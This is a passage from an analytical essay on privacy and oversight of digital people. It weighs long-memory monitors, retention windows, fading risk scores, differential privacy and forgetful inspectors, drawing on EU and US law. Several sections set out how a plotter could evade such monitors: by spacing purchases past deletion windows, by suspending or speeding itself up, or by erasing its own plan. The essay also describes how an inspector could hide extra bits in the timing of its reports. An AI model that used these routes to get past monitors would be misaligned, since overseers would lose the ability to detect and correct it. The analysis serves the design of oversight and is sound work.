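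*Chatrie* helps critics of long-memory monitors more than the mosaic theory did. They can object to an archive that lets an overseer pick out any part of anyone's life, without having to say how long an action history must be to become intrusive. A long-memory monitor keeps such an archive by design. The Court also refused to treat the data as something Chatrie had freely shared with Google, because people can hardly live a modern life without their phones. A digital person has even less choice, since it cannot affect the outside world at all without actuation.

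The ruling still gives the critics less than they want. It did not order Google to stop keeping the data, and police can examine such data with a valid warrant. The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so it would not stop a private company from running a monitor on its own initiative, and no court has decided whether it protects digital people. The justices were also concerned with where people go and whom they see, and it takes a further step to get from that to what someone thinks.

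### When the observer forgets nothing

Defenders of long records have several replies to the argument. Most are convincing for ordinary observers but less convincing for an observer with a permanent and complete memory.

People infer each other's thoughts all day, and nobody regards this as a violation. Gorsuch put a similar challenge to the majority in *Chatrie*, asking why tracking someone digitally for an hour or two invades their privacy when an officer tailing them for the same time would not. The best answer is that the officer has to decide in advance whom to follow. Inferring thoughts in everyday life is tolerable largely because people miss most of what happens, forget much of the rest and are bad at spotting lies. A monitor that keeps everything has in effect followed everyone from the start, so the comparison fails. A friend of forty years may know someone better than any log could,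 but people choose their friends and usually know a good deal about them in return.

Another reply is that an overseer who reads a plan in someone's memory has found the plan, while one who reads four orders can only infer it and may be wrong. Rainey and Cabrera's points about brain data suggest that this exaggerates the difference. An overseer could copy a digital person's internal states exactly, which nobody can do with a human brain, but would still have to work out what they meant. A permanent record also narrows the gap by making inferences from actions more reliable. It supplies more evidence each year, and an analyst who fails today can try again later with a better method.

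Some of the gap remains, because even a long list of orders is not a confession, and a person can still truthfully say that the monitor has misunderstood them. That has some value, but a wrong theory can do its own damage. A hobbyist whose profile (a description of someone's beliefs, aims or character inferred from their action history) wrongly identifies them as a plotter has kept their real thoughts private, but is unlikely to find much comfort in that.

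Human-rights law offers a more principled defence of policing a digital person's actions rather than its thoughts, because it already distinguishes between the two. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights, governments may never restrict the freedom to hold a thought or belief. They may restrict how people express or act on their beliefs, if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for a purpose such as public safety. They may also restrict the right to a private life, which would cover most of an ordinary action history, under much the same conditions.

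This reply still justifies watching actions, but it doesn't justify every use of the records. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, has said that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts. A government that respected this rule during questioning, but worked out a person's beliefs from ten years of purchases and messages, would be evading it.

Still, inference from conduct cannot always count as forced disclosure. Criminal courts infer intentions from what defendants did, and could hardly convict anyone of murder otherwise. One difference is that a court asks about the intention behind an alleged crime, while a monitor that profiles everybody looks for intentions that might one day lead to a crime. The law's distinction between thought and action gives much more support to a monitor that infers aims only after something specific has raised suspicion.

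The best reply is that people choose their actions, but thoughts often come unchosen, including ones the thinker finds shameful or absurd. Someone who reads a mind sees all of these thoughts, while someone who watches actions sees only what the person chose to do. This difference is important because privacy is largely about control over what others learn.

A monitor's complete memory weakens this reply too. A digital person chooses each order and message, but it doesn't choose what thousands of them reveal together, and it may not remember the early ones as well as the monitor does. It also can't allow for methods of analysis not yet invented. Some of what a log contains isn't meaningfully chosen, such as how long the person hesitated before answering or how its writing changed when it was upset. The person could be sure of controlling what the log reveals only if it stopped acting on the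 world.

But even a perfect record of actions leaves out thoughts that are never acted on. Suppose a digital person spends two years imagining the prohibited machine in detail, is tempted to build it, decides against it, and never orders a part or mentions it to anyone. An overseer that read the person's mind could quickly find this and might well raise an alarm, but an action monitor would find nothing, however long it kept its records. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. A long-memory monitor may expose the aims that someone acts on, including some they meant to hide, but it leaves them free to consider something terrible and decide not to do it.

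## The case for deleting records after a fixed time

The simplest way to limit what an action history reveals is to erase each record after a fixed time. People who favour this accept that the monitor has to keep some records, but they don't think it has to keep them forever.

Most other safeguards depend on how people treat a record that still exists. Access rules work only while staff obey them, and encryption works only while the keys stay secret. Once a record and all its backups are gone, its privacy no longer depends on anyone's conduct, because thieves can't steal it and courts can't subpoena it.

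Deleting a record also prevents its owner from finding a new use for it later. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) describes a French procedure that appears to let criminal investigators use data that companies had stored for national security. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that authorities may use retained data only for the original purpose or a more important one.

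The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the best-known case for deletion in *Delete* (2009). For most of history, people forgot by default because remembering took effort. Cheap storage and search engines have now made remembering the default. One of the book's examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Vancouver psychotherapist who tried to drive into the United States in 2006 to collect a friend from the airport. A border guard looked him up online and found a 2001 article that mentioned his taking LSD in the 1960s. Feldmar was then barred from the country for drug use almost forty years earlier.

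Mayer-Schönberger proposes that anyone who saves a file should have to choose an expiry date, when the computer would delete it. This is partly so that people get used to asking how long information stays useful.

A fuller record might have helped Feldmar, because it would have shown the guard the decades that followed the one old fact. A monitor could make better use of such a record than a border guard could, because a machine has time to read everything. But this would protect people from an unfair profile by compiling a more thorough one, and someone who has put a part of their life behind them may not want an accurate account of it either.

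EU law contains a weaker version of the idea. Under the storage limitation principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies someone only for as long as the purpose for holding it requires. The regulation sets no fixed period and allows longer storage for archives, research and statistics. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency, under the GDPR. SCHUFA had kept records of people's release from their debts for three years, although the release was meant to give them a fresh start and the public insolvency register deleted the records after six months.

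The GDPR's storage limitation principle would only weakly restrain a monitor that keeps long records. If the monitor's purpose is to catch plots of unknown length, any record might still be useful, so the owner can always say that the purpose requires keeping it. The GDPR also protects only "natural persons", meaning humans, and a separate directive covers the police.

### Where the EU's judges drew the line

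The EU's Court of Justice has spent twelve years deciding when governments may make phone and internet companies keep records about everybody. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down the 2006 EU directive that required this. According to *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), the court found that the directive interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection. The judges objected partly to the retention period, because the directive gave countries no objective test for choosing its length and did not distinguish between more and less useful kinds of data.

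*Tele2/Watson* (2016) extended the reasoning to national laws in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Under the ruling, governments could not require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. They could require it only for people, places or periods with some connection to serious crime. Some national authorities have since treated a limited retention period as enough to make a law "targeted". Mildebrath and González Vidal cite Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, for the view that it is not. On that view, a monitor that records every digital person is not targeted, even if it keeps the records for only 30 days.

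The Court loosened its position in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which allows governments to require more data retention for more serious purposes. A government facing a genuine threat to national security may order companies to keep everybody's traffic and location data for a limited time. To fight serious crime, it may order them to keep everybody's IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. To fight any crime, it may order them to keep basic identity data.

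The limit on national security orders has not worked well, because governments can renew them. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, say that retention on this ground has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark. Both work for digital-rights groups and oppose blanket retention, but they point to a real weakness of fixed windows. Even if each record is deleted on time, the archive always contains everyone's most recent activity. They also stress that the Court treats keeping data and looking at it as separate intrusions, so keeping it needs a justification even if nobody ever looks at it.

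A second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, in 2024, concerned a French agency that warns people who share copyrighted works online. The Court allowed companies to keep everyone's IP addresses for fighting even minor offences, if a "watertight" separation prevents anyone from combining them with other stored data. It also required an independent check before the agency could connect the same person to a suspected infringement for a third time, because a series of films or books can reveal more about someone than one title. This reasoning is close to the mosaic theory, but the Court set a specific threshold.

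Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, wants to extend the 2024 approach to all traffic and location data. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his opinion of 3 September, in a case about a Belgian law. In his view, blanket retention could be lawful if companies kept the categories of data apart for the whole retention period and nobody could use them together. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

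If they agree, the law would allow long records only if nobody links them, but the purpose of a long-memory monitor is to link records. All four purchases in the four-part plot belong to one category, so a monitor confined to orders could still connect them and catch the plotter. It would have more trouble clearing the hobbyist, because it could not check the buyer's messages for an innocent explanation.

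New EU legislation has fallen behind schedule. The European Commission planned to finish an impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and said a proposal could follow by mid-year. By July it had not published the assessment, and González Vidal and Mildebrath considered a proposal less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations. In late November, Berthélémy and Lund were still writing about the Commission's plans.

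Germany's own plan for three months' storage has got further. The federal government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026), to the upper house on 1 May. The bill would apply the three-month period to IP addresses and add a power to preserve other traffic data. A parliamentary committee held a hearing on it on 7 October, according to the Bundestag's *Anhörung zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung im Strafverfahren* (2026). The bill was apparently still pending on 16 November, when the Pirate Party's *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (2026) urged parliament to reject it.

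### What each window misses

A monitor that deletes records after *W* months can link two actions only if they happened no more than *W* months apart. The four orders came in months 1, 8, 16 and 24.

| Retention window | Most orders visible at once | When |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | Each order appears alone |
| 12 months | 2 | A with B, then B with C, then C with D |
| 15 months | 3 | A, B and C, in month 16 |
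| 23 months | 4 | Month 24 |

The 15-month monitor comes closest in month 16. By month 24 it has deleted the orders for A and B, so it has records of only two parts on the day the plotter buys the last one.

A plotter who knows the window can do better than this. If the monitor raises an alarm only when its records include all four parts, the plotter can buy three at once, wait until those records expire, and buy the fourth. With a 12-month window, that takes just over a year. If the monitor raises an alarm at any two parts, the plotter has to wait out the window between purchases, which takes just over three years.

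The stricter rule would also flag many people by coincidence. Suppose again that 1% of a billion people buy each part over two years, and that buying one part doesn't affect the chance of buying another. About 590,000 people would buy at least two of the four. A 12-month window would exclude some of them, but the monitor would still flag hundreds of thousands.

A plotter can still evade a monitor that deletes records after a fixed time, but only by moving slowly enough that the early records are gone before the plot is complete. For humans this delay is a real obstacle, because accomplices lose interest or talk, and people change their minds. How much harm gets through depends on how many plots are that slow.

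Police requests suggest that few investigations need very old data. In figures that EU countries reported for a 2011 review, about 70% of the retained data that police requested was no more than three months old, and about 90% was no more than six months old. These figures understate the demand for old records, because police can't request data that companies have already deleted. In countries with mandatory retention, police most often ask for data up to a year old, while in countries without it they mostly ask for data three to six months old. Internet fraud and the sexual abuse of children tend to come to light late, so the few cases that need old data include some of the worst.

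### Softer ways to forget

A monitor could keep different kinds of record for different lengths of time, as Italy does with phone data. Companies there keep ordinary call records for 24 months, internet traffic records for 12, and records of unanswered calls for 30 days. A monitor could keep orders for machine parts for two years, which would catch the four-part plot, and personal messages for only a month, which would delete most of the correspondence that reveals someone's private life.

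Setting different retention periods for different kinds of action works if the designers correctly guess which kinds will matter. A plotter who knows the rules can take the revealing steps through whichever kind of action is deleted soonest, for instance by messaging a friend to buy part B. Exceptions for serious cases also tend to extend retention for everyone. Italian investigators can in practice go back 72 months in organised crime and terrorism cases. A phone company can't know today which calls will matter to a mafia trial in six years, so the longest period effectively applies to everyone's calls.

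Another design deletes everyone's records quickly but stops the deletion for anyone who comes under suspicion. European lawyers call this a quick freeze. Digital-rights groups prefer it to blanket retention because most people's records are still deleted. Austria and Slovenia, which have no general retention law, rely on it.

The freeze can save only what the monitor hasn't yet deleted. Suppose the plotter's partner boasts to a neighbour in month 8, and the neighbour informs the authorities. If the normal window is 30 days, the monitor has already deleted the order for A and will end up with only those for B, C and D. If the window is 12 months, the freeze saves A as well, and the monitor has all four orders by month 24. But the freeze would then have to last 16 months, longer than any of the fixed limits that Mildebrath and González Vidal list for existing European freezes, which run from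 60 days in Slovenia to a year in Austria and Portugal.

Without the neighbour, nobody would have frozen any records, because the orders give no reason for suspicion until someone has linked them. A quick freeze is therefore a useful addition to a window but a poor replacement for it. With digital people, it would also be hard to decide whose records to freeze. If one of forty copies comes under suspicion, the other thirty-nine may share the plan, but freezing all their records would treat them as suspects because of who they were before the copying.

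A fading risk score tries to remember the danger and forget the details. Suppose each of the four parts adds 1 point to the buyer's score, and the score halves every 12 months. When a new order arrives, the monitor reduces the old score for the time that has passed, adds the new point and deletes the order. It needs to store only a number and a date for each person. In month 24,

score = 2^(−23/12) + 2^(−16/12) + 2^(−8/12) + 1 ≈ 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.63 + 1 ≈ 2.29.

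A threshold of 2.25 would flag the plotter in month 24, when a 12-month window would show only two orders. But it would also flag someone who buys three of the parts in one month, or part A three times, because both score 3 and the score doesn't show which parts a person has. Faster fading doesn't help, because if the score halved every month, the plotter would finish on about 1.004, almost the same as a customer who had just bought only D.

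The fading score is also a profile, even if it takes up only a few bytes, because it is a judgement about how dangerous somebody is. Keeping it isn't really forgetting, and once the monitor has deleted the evidence, that person can no longer contest the score.

Suppose the monitor made a mistake in month 1, and it was actually another copy of the same mind that ordered part A. Without that order the score would be about 2.03, and there would be no alarm. The accused person can't prove this, and a human reviewer can't check it, because the monitor erased the order almost two years ago. In the 2020 *La Quadrature du Net* case, the Court required a human to review every hit when a government has companies automatically analyse everyone's traffic data, but here the reviewer would see only the score of 2.29.

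In another SCHUFA ruling in 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision about someone if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a monitor's owner could not dismiss a score as harmless just because the records behind it had been deleted. The fairest fix is probably to remove each point from the score when its evidence is deleted, but then the score would cover only the period for which records are kept. Alternatively, the monitor could give people signed copies of their records before deleting its own. People could use these copies to defend themselves, but others could steal or demand them, and anyone who threw theirs away might look guilty.

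### Thirty days on whose clock?

Retention laws are based on the assumption that record keepers and the people they record experience time at the same rate. For a digital person running at 1,000 times human speed, 30 calendar days last about 82 years, while 30 days of experience take 43 minutes. A 30-day limit therefore has to specify whether it counts calendar time or the time the digital person experiences.

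A retention period measured in calendar time is easy to enforce and suits harm that depends on the physical world. A machine part takes days to deliver however quickly the buyer thinks, so a monitor still needs 23 calendar months of records to see all four orders. The drawback is the size of the record. If the same person sent 20 messages per subjective day, the log would hold about 14 million messages, compared with 14,000 for a human.

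Such a window also gives fast people almost no chance to outgrow what they have done. Feldmar got into trouble over something forty years old, but a fast person would live through forty years in about 15 days. A foolish message from last month would already be a lifetime old to its author.

Measuring the window in the watched person's own time would solve that problem, because everyone would live through the same amount of time before their records were deleted. But it would make the monitor nearly useless against physical plots. A 12-month window would expire in under nine hours of calendar time, so the plotter could order part A in the morning and part B the next day without both orders ever being in the record together. A 30-day window would close before a human investigator had finished reading the first alarm. Investigators who ran equally fast could keep up with the record, but they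 would still have to wait for suppliers in other countries to answer.

The monitor would also need information on how fast the person runs. It can't measure this from outside, so it would have to rely on the hardware's operator or collect a log of the person's speed. That log would itself be sensitive, since it might show when the person was thinking hard or had shut down for a while.

A determined plotter can exploit a fixed deletion window whether it is measured in calendar time or in the plotter's own experienced time. If it is measured in calendar time, the plotter can have itself suspended after every purchase and wake when the record has expired, so it never experiences the wait that would wear down a human conspirator. With experienced time, it can speed itself up and live through the whole window overnight. Using experienced time also puts innocent people at risk when they are suspended.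 If an owner switches someone off for ten years, that person's records don't expire during those years, and thieves have all that time to find them.

Some reasons for deleting records depend on calendar time, and others on how much time the digital person has experienced. The risk of theft or a court order grows with calendar time, because thieves and courts mostly act at the world's pace. Whether someone has outgrown an action depends on how much they have lived through since. Deleting a record as soon as it reaches a limit on either kind of time addresses both concerns, but it lets plotters wait out whichever limit is easier. Keeping the record until it reaches both limits prevents this, but retains the most data.

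It seems better to set different retention periods for different kinds of action. A monitor could keep records of orders for physical goods for a long calendar period, since the physical world moves slowly and this limits how many orders anyone can usefully make. For messages between digital people running at 1,000 times human speed, one calendar day would cover about 2.7 subjective years, long enough to catch most schemes they could carry out entirely among themselves. Neither period suits messages to humans. A human accomplice may take a week to reply, so a plot that depends on one can stretch over months, and a monitor that keeps messages long enough to catch it will also keep subjective centuries of the digital person's letters to human friends.

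## The case for disclosing only totals or verdicts

A file of someone's letters does most of its damage when somebody else reads it. Blackmail, gossip and wrongful arrest all depend on another person getting the information. So another way to protect people is to let a monitor keep extensive records about them but disclose very little to others.

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, distinguish privacy from confidentiality. Privacy is a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, while confidentiality is an organisation's ability to stop the information it has collected from getting out. Disclosing only totals or verdicts protects confidentiality, but it gives people no control over what the monitor records. It also won't satisfy anyone who thinks that an accurate model of a mind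 violates that mind's privacy even if nobody sees the model.

A monitor could disclose only totals, such as the number of people who bought part D this month, or only verdicts about individuals. Totals can come with a strong mathematical guarantee of privacy, but that guarantee makes them almost useless for catching a plotter. Verdicts can be used to catch plotters, but people's privacy then depends on whoever delivers the verdicts.

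### Hiding one person in a count

An exact total can reveal what one person did. Suppose a monitor reports on Monday that 522 people in a town have bought part A, and on Tuesday that 523 have. Anyone who knows that only Jessie placed an order between the two reports can tell that she bought part A. Kifer and colleagues use the same two numbers for a census count of 52-year-old women. How much a reader can learn about Jessie from the totals depends on what they already know, and experts disagree about how much knowledge to assume.

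Differential privacy avoids this question by making the output random. The monitor adds a random number to the count before publishing it, so a reader who sees 525 can't tell whether the true figure is 522 or 523. Formally, a monitor *M* is differentially private if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D′* that differ in only one person's record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

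The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If δ (delta) is zero, changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.7 when ε is 1.

*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates ε with a survey method from 1965. Someone facing an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and let the second flip choose the answer. They give the true answer three times in four, so a "yes" is three times as likely from someone for whom it is true as from someone for whom it is false, which makes e^ε = 3 and ε ≈ 1.1. One "yes" proves little about the person who gave it, but a researcher with thousands of answers can correct for the coin flips and estimate the true share.

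For a count, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which the probability of a noise value *x* is proportional to e^(−ε|*x*|). If the monitor publishes 525, the noise was 2 if the true count is 523 and 3 if it is 522, and a noise value of 2 is e^ε times as likely as 3. For any published number, the two possible noise values differ in size by at most 1, so the number is never more than e^ε times as likely under one true count as under the other. The average error is about 1/ε, so with ε = 0.1 the published figure is typically off by about 10, which hardly matters in a count of 50,000.

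The δ term allows the guarantee a small amount of failure, and Kifer and colleagues warn that people often misinterpret it. A monitor that gave each person a 1% chance of having their whole action history published would satisfy the formula with δ = 0.01. In a population of a billion, that would expose about ten million people, so δ has to be much smaller than one in a billion.

Cyffers stresses that nobody can weaken the guarantee later by analysing the output more cleverly. Removing names from records offers no such assurance. Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and sex were enough to single out 87.1% of people in the 1990 US census. But the guarantee covers only what a monitor publishes, so anyone who steals the records behind the count gets them without any noise.

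*DPMon* (Trevisan, 2025) applied differential privacy to a week of internet traffic from a campus with about 21,000 students and staff. Almost 8% of them had visited Wikipedia, and the tool measured that share with negligible error at ε = 1. Only about 0.2%, a few dozen people, had visited a physics forum, and that estimate became stable only at ε = 5 or more, which gives weaker privacy. Trevisan considers this desirable, because a visit to an obscure site reveals more about someone than a visit to Wikipedia. But it is a problem for an overseer looking for a plotter, because a single person secretly collecting four machine parts is much rarer than a visitor to the physics forum.

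### At most 2.7 times better than a lottery

Suppose everything a monitor outputs, including its alarms, is differentially private for each person's whole record. Let *D* be the records if a particular person has ordered all four parts, and *D′* the same records except that this person has ordered nothing suspicious. Let *S* be every output that contains an alarm about them. The formula becomes

P(alarm | harmful record) ≤ e^ε · P(alarm | harmless record) + δ.

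The left side is the detection rate, and the probability on the right is the false alarm rate. With ε = 1, δ = 0 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detection rate can't exceed 2.718 × 0.001, or about 0.27%.

Flagging 0.1% of people at random would catch 0.1% of the plotters on average, so this monitor is at most 2.7 times better than random selection. If a billion people include 100 plotters, it would flag about a million innocent people and catch about a quarter of one plotter on average. An alarm would raise the probability that someone is a plotter from 1 in 10 million to at most 2.7 in 10 million.

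In *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, Wasserman and Zhou (2008) proved the version of this limit without δ for any statistical test that uses the output. The limit therefore holds regardless of how long the monitor's memory is or how good its analysts are. Better engineering can't remove it, because an alarm that reliably catches a plotter has to depend on what the plotter did, and a differentially private output can't depend much on any one person's actions.

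A larger ε loosens the limit. With δ = 0 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the highest possible detection rates are:

| ε | e^ε | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 99.9% |

At ε = 7 a monitor could catch nearly every plotter, but only because one person's record could make an alarm about a thousand times as likely. That is a weak privacy guarantee, although Trevisan notes that real systems commonly use values of ε between 2 and 10. The US Census Bureau also accepted a fairly loose guarantee for its 2020 redistricting data. Kifer and colleagues calculate that someone testing for a change in one person's record, with a 1% false positive rate, could detect it up to 49% of the time. This is a worst case, in which the tester knows everything except which of two records the person supplied. Such a guarantee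 is easier to accept for a census than for a monitor of a billion people, because a 1% false alarm rate would mean ten million false accusations.

Overseers could apply the guarantee to each action rather than to each person's whole record. Turning a harmless record into the plotter's then takes four changes, one for each order, and each change can multiply the probability of an alarm by up to e^ε. At ε = 1 the total factor is e⁴, or about 55, which raises the highest possible detection rate to 5.5%. But the factor grows with the number of actions, so someone who has sent thousands of messages gets no useful protection for the record as a whole. The guarantee would hide a single purchase but expose the person's overall profile, which matters more for mental privacy.

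Copies of one mind also fit the definition badly. If forty copies all buy part A, the count rises by 40, which would probably be noticeable despite a typical error of 10. Totals may therefore work better against digital plotters who act in bulk than against human ones, but they also protect the privacy of similar copies less than a lone human's.

Another problem is that differential privacy doesn't prevent inferences about a person drawn from other people's data. Kifer and colleagues give the example of a long study, begun in the 1950s, that established the link between smoking and cancer. An insurer can use that link to infer that a young smoker today has a raised risk of cancer. The inference may be unwelcome, but Kifer and colleagues don't count it as a breach of the smoker's privacy, because the study didn't use the smoker's data.

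That seems right for people who are only loosely alike. But analysts who have studied thirty-nine copies of a mind may be able to predict how the fortieth behaves when lonely or ashamed, without using its record. By the same reasoning, the fortieth copy has lost no privacy, though it might reasonably think it has.

Totals have some uses. If the number of people who own all four parts jumped from 10 to 200, a noisy count with ε = 1 would show it, because the error would usually be one or two. The overseer could then ask suppliers of part D to check their customers, or guard whatever the machine might damage, without identifying anyone. Totals could also show how often hobbyists buy all four parts, which would help in setting an alarm rule. More complicated rules are harder to learn under this restriction. Cyffers reports that the best ordinary programs classify about 90% of images correctly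 on a standard test, while a fully differentially private one with ε = 8 classifies 39.2% correctly.

### Privacy for everyone except the targets

Differential privacy limits detection because it protects plotters as much as everyone else. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) removes that protection from the people an overseer is looking for. It divides a population into "targeted" people, such as terrorists or carriers of a dangerous infection, and "protected" people, meaning everybody else. The private data are each person's contacts.

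Their definition, protected differential privacy, uses the same formula but applies it to fewer comparisons. The two sets of records being compared must have the same people as targets and may differ only in the contacts of one protected person. The formula therefore no longer applies to a comparison between a plotter's real record and an innocent version of it, so it puts no limit on detecting the plotter.

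Action against targets can endanger protected people by exposing them as the targets' contacts. If the police raid one criminal group and then go straight to another across town, an observer may guess that somebody known to both groups, such as a doctor with patients in each, led them there.

The search begins with one known target, on the assumption that an investigator can discover anyone's status with some effort. The investigator checks all of that target's contacts, then the contacts of each new target, until no unchecked contacts remain. This step needs no noise because it always finds the whole connected group of targets, whatever contacts the protected people have.

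To find a separate group, the investigator scores everyone else by closeness to the known targets, for instance by counting shared contacts. The method adds Laplace noise to each score, and the investigator checks people in order of their noisy scores until they find another target. The output lists only targets. Finding *k* separate groups uses a privacy budget of (*k* − 1)ε, however many people the investigator checks.

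Kearns and colleagues tested the method on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared in the same film, and on a network of 956,043 scientists, linked if they had written a paper together. Neither network came with targets, so they chose some with a random spreading process. They set ε to 1/20 for each new group and compared the noisy search with an ordinary one.

When one group of targets was much larger than the rest, the noisy search found almost as many targets as the ordinary one. The risk factor, which is the most that a protected person's data could multiply any risk, levelled off at about 1.17 in that case. With several medium-sized groups, the noisy search fell further behind, and with many tiny groups both searches did badly. The risk factor stayed below 2 throughout, and the results for scientists were similar to those for actors.

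This method works well for finding conspirators who know each other, such as four linked copies that each order one part, but poorly for finding loners. If 100 plotters had no contact with one another, each would be a separate group, and finding them all would bring the privacy loss to 99/20 = 4.95. The risk factor could then reach about 141. Shared contacts also might not point to loners at all.

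Kearns and colleagues point out that an overseer who investigated every person would achieve perfect privacy under this definition, with ε = 0, because the search wouldn't use anyone's contacts. They reject this option as too expensive and hard to defend socially, but it shows that the definition counts only what the output reveals about contacts and ignores the intrusion of being investigated. If investigating a digital person meant reading its mind, an overseer could read every mind in the population and still meet the definition of perfect privacy.

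Somebody also has to decide who counts as a target. A government could include its peaceful critics, and every theorem would still hold. Any criminal law faces a version of this problem, and legislatures and courts could restrict the category to people who commit listed crimes. But the method also assumes that a person's status never changes and that an investigation always identifies it correctly. Someone who has bought three of the four parts may not yet have decided whether to buy the last. Their status depends on what they intend, which an investigator could misjudge or be able to learn only by looking inside their mind.

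### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman describe a forgetful inspector, a digital mind that would have full access to a private computer but reveal only a verdict. They suggest making its source code public so that everyone involved can check how it works.

More than a decade earlier, Shulman (2010) described a similar arrangement in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, for two states that distrust each other but want to restrict a dangerous technology. They could send joint teams of emulated inspectors into both countries, with members loyal to each side. The inspectors' messages would be public, and short enough that it would be hard to hide coded information in them. Each inspector would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so neither country would need to worry that the team might use what it learned to plan an attack.

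In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends the idea to everyday policing in an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". An em can create a "spur", a copy that does a short task and then ends or retires. Police spurs study private information and report only the legal violations they find. Hanson also describes a "safe" that holds two spurs and releases a single bit. One em can use it to show another that they would agree if they both knew a secret, without revealing the secret.

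A detective who searches someone's flat for a weapon also sees their letters and remembers them. An inspector that reports only a verdict and then forgets what it saw is more discreet than any human detective. Many digital people might prefer an hour with such an inspector to a permanent file of everything they have sent. But the inspector can also read their thoughts, so accepting it means giving up the privacy of thought that an action monitor is supposed to respect.

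Its verdicts also lack the guarantee that protects totals. If an inspector always reports plotters and never reports anyone else, changing one person's record can move the probability of an alarm from 0 to 1. No value of ε permits that unless δ is 1, in which case the formula guarantees nothing.

### Four visits and no memory

An inspector that may examine only new actions misses the four-part plot, as a monitor with no memory does, because it finds only one lawful order on each visit.

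Letting the inspector read the plotter's mind would help only if the plan were there to find. A plotter could use the inspector's method by leaving the plan with its human partner and erasing its own memory of it. The partner would then send one instruction at a time, each for an ordinary purchase. Bostrom and Shulman also expect cryptography to make some things easier to hide in a digital world.

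The overseer could instead keep every order in an archive and let the inspector read all of it on each visit. This would catch the plot in month 24, but only because the archive keeps the records that the inspector forgets. The inspector's forgetting protects people from the inspector, but thieves could still steal the archive and courts could still demand it. The inspector could also leave itself a short sealed note after each visit. That would make it a long-memory monitor, and how much privacy it preserved would depend on what the note had to contain.

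Forgetting also has a practical drawback. Hanson notes that spurs give up the chance to learn from their tasks. An inspector that mistakes a hobbyist for a plotter in March may make the same mistake in April, when nobody can ask it to explain the first one.

Hanson's safe might help with appeals. The hobbyist could send a copy of a trusted lawyer into the safe with a fresh inspector and the evidence, and the safe would release only whether the lawyer thought the alarm was justified. This works only if someone has kept the evidence.

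### Twenty questions

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty of them can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Even though the inspector would forget every visit, the overseer would remember the answers. An overseer who could choose a new question for each visit might ask whether someone plans to leave their employer, then whether they have told anyone, then whether they feel guilty about it.

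A law could specify in advance which question the monitor answers. A long series of verdicts would then reveal very little about most people. If a monitor raises an alarm about 0.1% of people each month, a verdict of "no alarm" carries log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0014 bits of information, and 24 such monthly verdicts carry only about 0.03 bits. An alarm carries about 10 bits, so nearly all of the privacy loss falls on the people whom the monitor flags, some of whom are innocent.

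The timing of a verdict can reveal more than the verdict itself. If someone gets a clean verdict on Monday and an alarm on Tuesday, after placing only one order in between, the overseer learns that this order completed something suspicious. A verdict on one copy of a mind can also expose the other copies if the plan the inspector found was made before the copying.

Adding noise to each verdict slows the privacy loss but doesn't stop it. Under the simplest rule for combining differentially private outputs, their privacy budgets (ε) add up. One verdict with ε = 0.1 can multiply a probability by about 1.1, but 24 such monthly verdicts have a combined ε of 2.4, which allows a factor of 11. Kearns and colleagues also give a tighter rule for long series, in which the total grows with the square root of the number of outputs in exchange for a small δ. For 730 daily verdicts with ε = 0.01 each, the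 total is 7.3 by simple addition and about 3.5 by the tighter rule with δ set at one in a billion.

Either way the total keeps growing, and a digital person might live long enough for any fixed lifetime budget to run out. The overseer would then have to stop issuing verdicts about that person or withdraw the guarantee.

### What else an inspector could say

An inspector could also deliberately use the timing of its report to pass on more than its verdict. If it can report at any second of the day, its choice among 86,400 moments can carry about 16 extra bits. Over a year of daily visits, that adds up to about 750 bytes, roughly the length of a short letter. Shulman's short public messages wouldn't prevent this, so the inspector should also have to report at fixed times.

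Publishing the source code helps less if the inspector is a mind. The code of an emulation might show how it simulates neurons without showing whom it is loyal to. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements. If two sides build one together, the more capable side might hide something in it that the other can't detect. Bostrom and Shulman suggest having the less capable side design the bot and the more capable side check it. With an inspector, the less capable side might well be the human overseer, who would then need to design a mind good enough to search the minds of faster and cleverer people.

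Everyone would also need to know that the inspector had forgotten. Hanson expects that ems could afford to save a backup at least every five subjective minutes. A one-hour visit could therefore leave a dozen saved copies of the inspector, each remembering everything the inspector had seen by then. A promise to forget wouldn't prevent such copies, though sealed hardware or encrypted computation might.

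### What the inspector loses

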